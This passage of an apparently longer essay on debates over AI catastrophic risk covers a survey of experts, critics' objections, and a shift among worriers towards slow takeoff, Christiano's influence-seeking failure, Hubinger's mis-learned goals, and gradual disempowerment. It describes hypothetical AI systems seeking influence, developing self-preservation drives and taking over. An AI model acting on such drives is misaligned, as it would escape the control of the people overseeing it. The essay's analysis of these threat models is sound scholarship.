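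People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise machines more capable than themselves, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But few people knew the subject, so the 15 per cent amounts to three or four of them.

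Field also tested whether information would change minds. Each respondent read a short, randomly assigned passage, which was one of three warnings about technology, including one by Russell, or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had around twenty readers, and the test could have detected only a very large effect.

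The survey therefore cannot show that ignorance causes dismissal, since people may worry first and study the subject afterwards. Part of the correlation could come from the safety researchers alone, who knew the terms and were worried, and who mostly came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Nine in ten of the people Field wrote to never replied. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most did not know the name for the argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to the arguments.

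It is even less informative about the five critics. That paper gives LeCun's estimate of the danger as zero, but he told Russell that he understood the argument about the coffee robot. Pinker accepted orthogonality by name. Cegłowski summarised Bostrom's case well enough for his opponent to approve of the outline. Each of them also got something wrong about the stories, but they still disagreed where they got the stories right.

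### How the worriers changed the story

While the critics were mocking the story of a lone machine, some of the people worried about AI were moving away from it. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for a slow takeoff, which he defined as one where the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be extremely fast by any historical standard, but people would notice it happening.

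The next year, in *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano wrote that the usual picture of a malicious AI surprising its makers was probably wrong. He described two other failures. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, and slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they really want. In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because doing so helps them score well.

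Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the idea of trained-in goals further that same year. Suppose a program learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always green. It may learn to look for green things, and it will solve every maze until someone gives it one with a green wall. No one ordered it to find green things, so Pinker's joke about a robot that takes orders too literally doesn't apply. But his point about testing still holds, because a tester who tried exits of different colours would catch the fault.

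In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, described a catastrophe without a takeover. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and support. If machines supply more and more of these, that reason weakens, and people could lose control of the economy and the state without any machine seizing it.

That is not far from Chiang's picture of companies that nobody inside them can restrain, and Christiano's slow takeoff has much in common with Brooks's objection to surprise. But it is hard to find a worrier who credits any of the five with the change. It seems to have come more from arguments among the worriers and from the rise of machines that people train instead of program. The critics did get some credit in passing. Alexander called Chiang's comparison of capitalism and superintelligence "a good point" before rejecting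 how Chiang used it.

A critic might call this moving the goalposts, and that would be fair if someone told the sudden story to frighten people and the gradual one to answer objections. Otherwise, it is good to drop an assumption that many people doubt. Dropping it also helps the worriers' case less than it might seem. With six independent premises at 80 per cent each, the chance that all are true was about 26 per cent, and removing fast self-improvement raises it to 33 per cent. But a slow disaster gives people longer to notice and respond. If that lowers premise 6 from 80 to 60 per cent, the total falls to about 25 per cent, slightly below the original figure.

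Yudkowsky has changed less than most. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which focuses on goals acquired in training but still expects a superintelligence to win outright. Some reviewers repeated the older jibes. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, which repeats Cegłowski's comparison to religion and doesn't make any premise less likely. Clara Collier argued in the magazine Asterisk that the claim that humanity gets only one try depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. All five critics had doubted the same premise, but Collier edits Asterisk, which many of the people worried about AI read.
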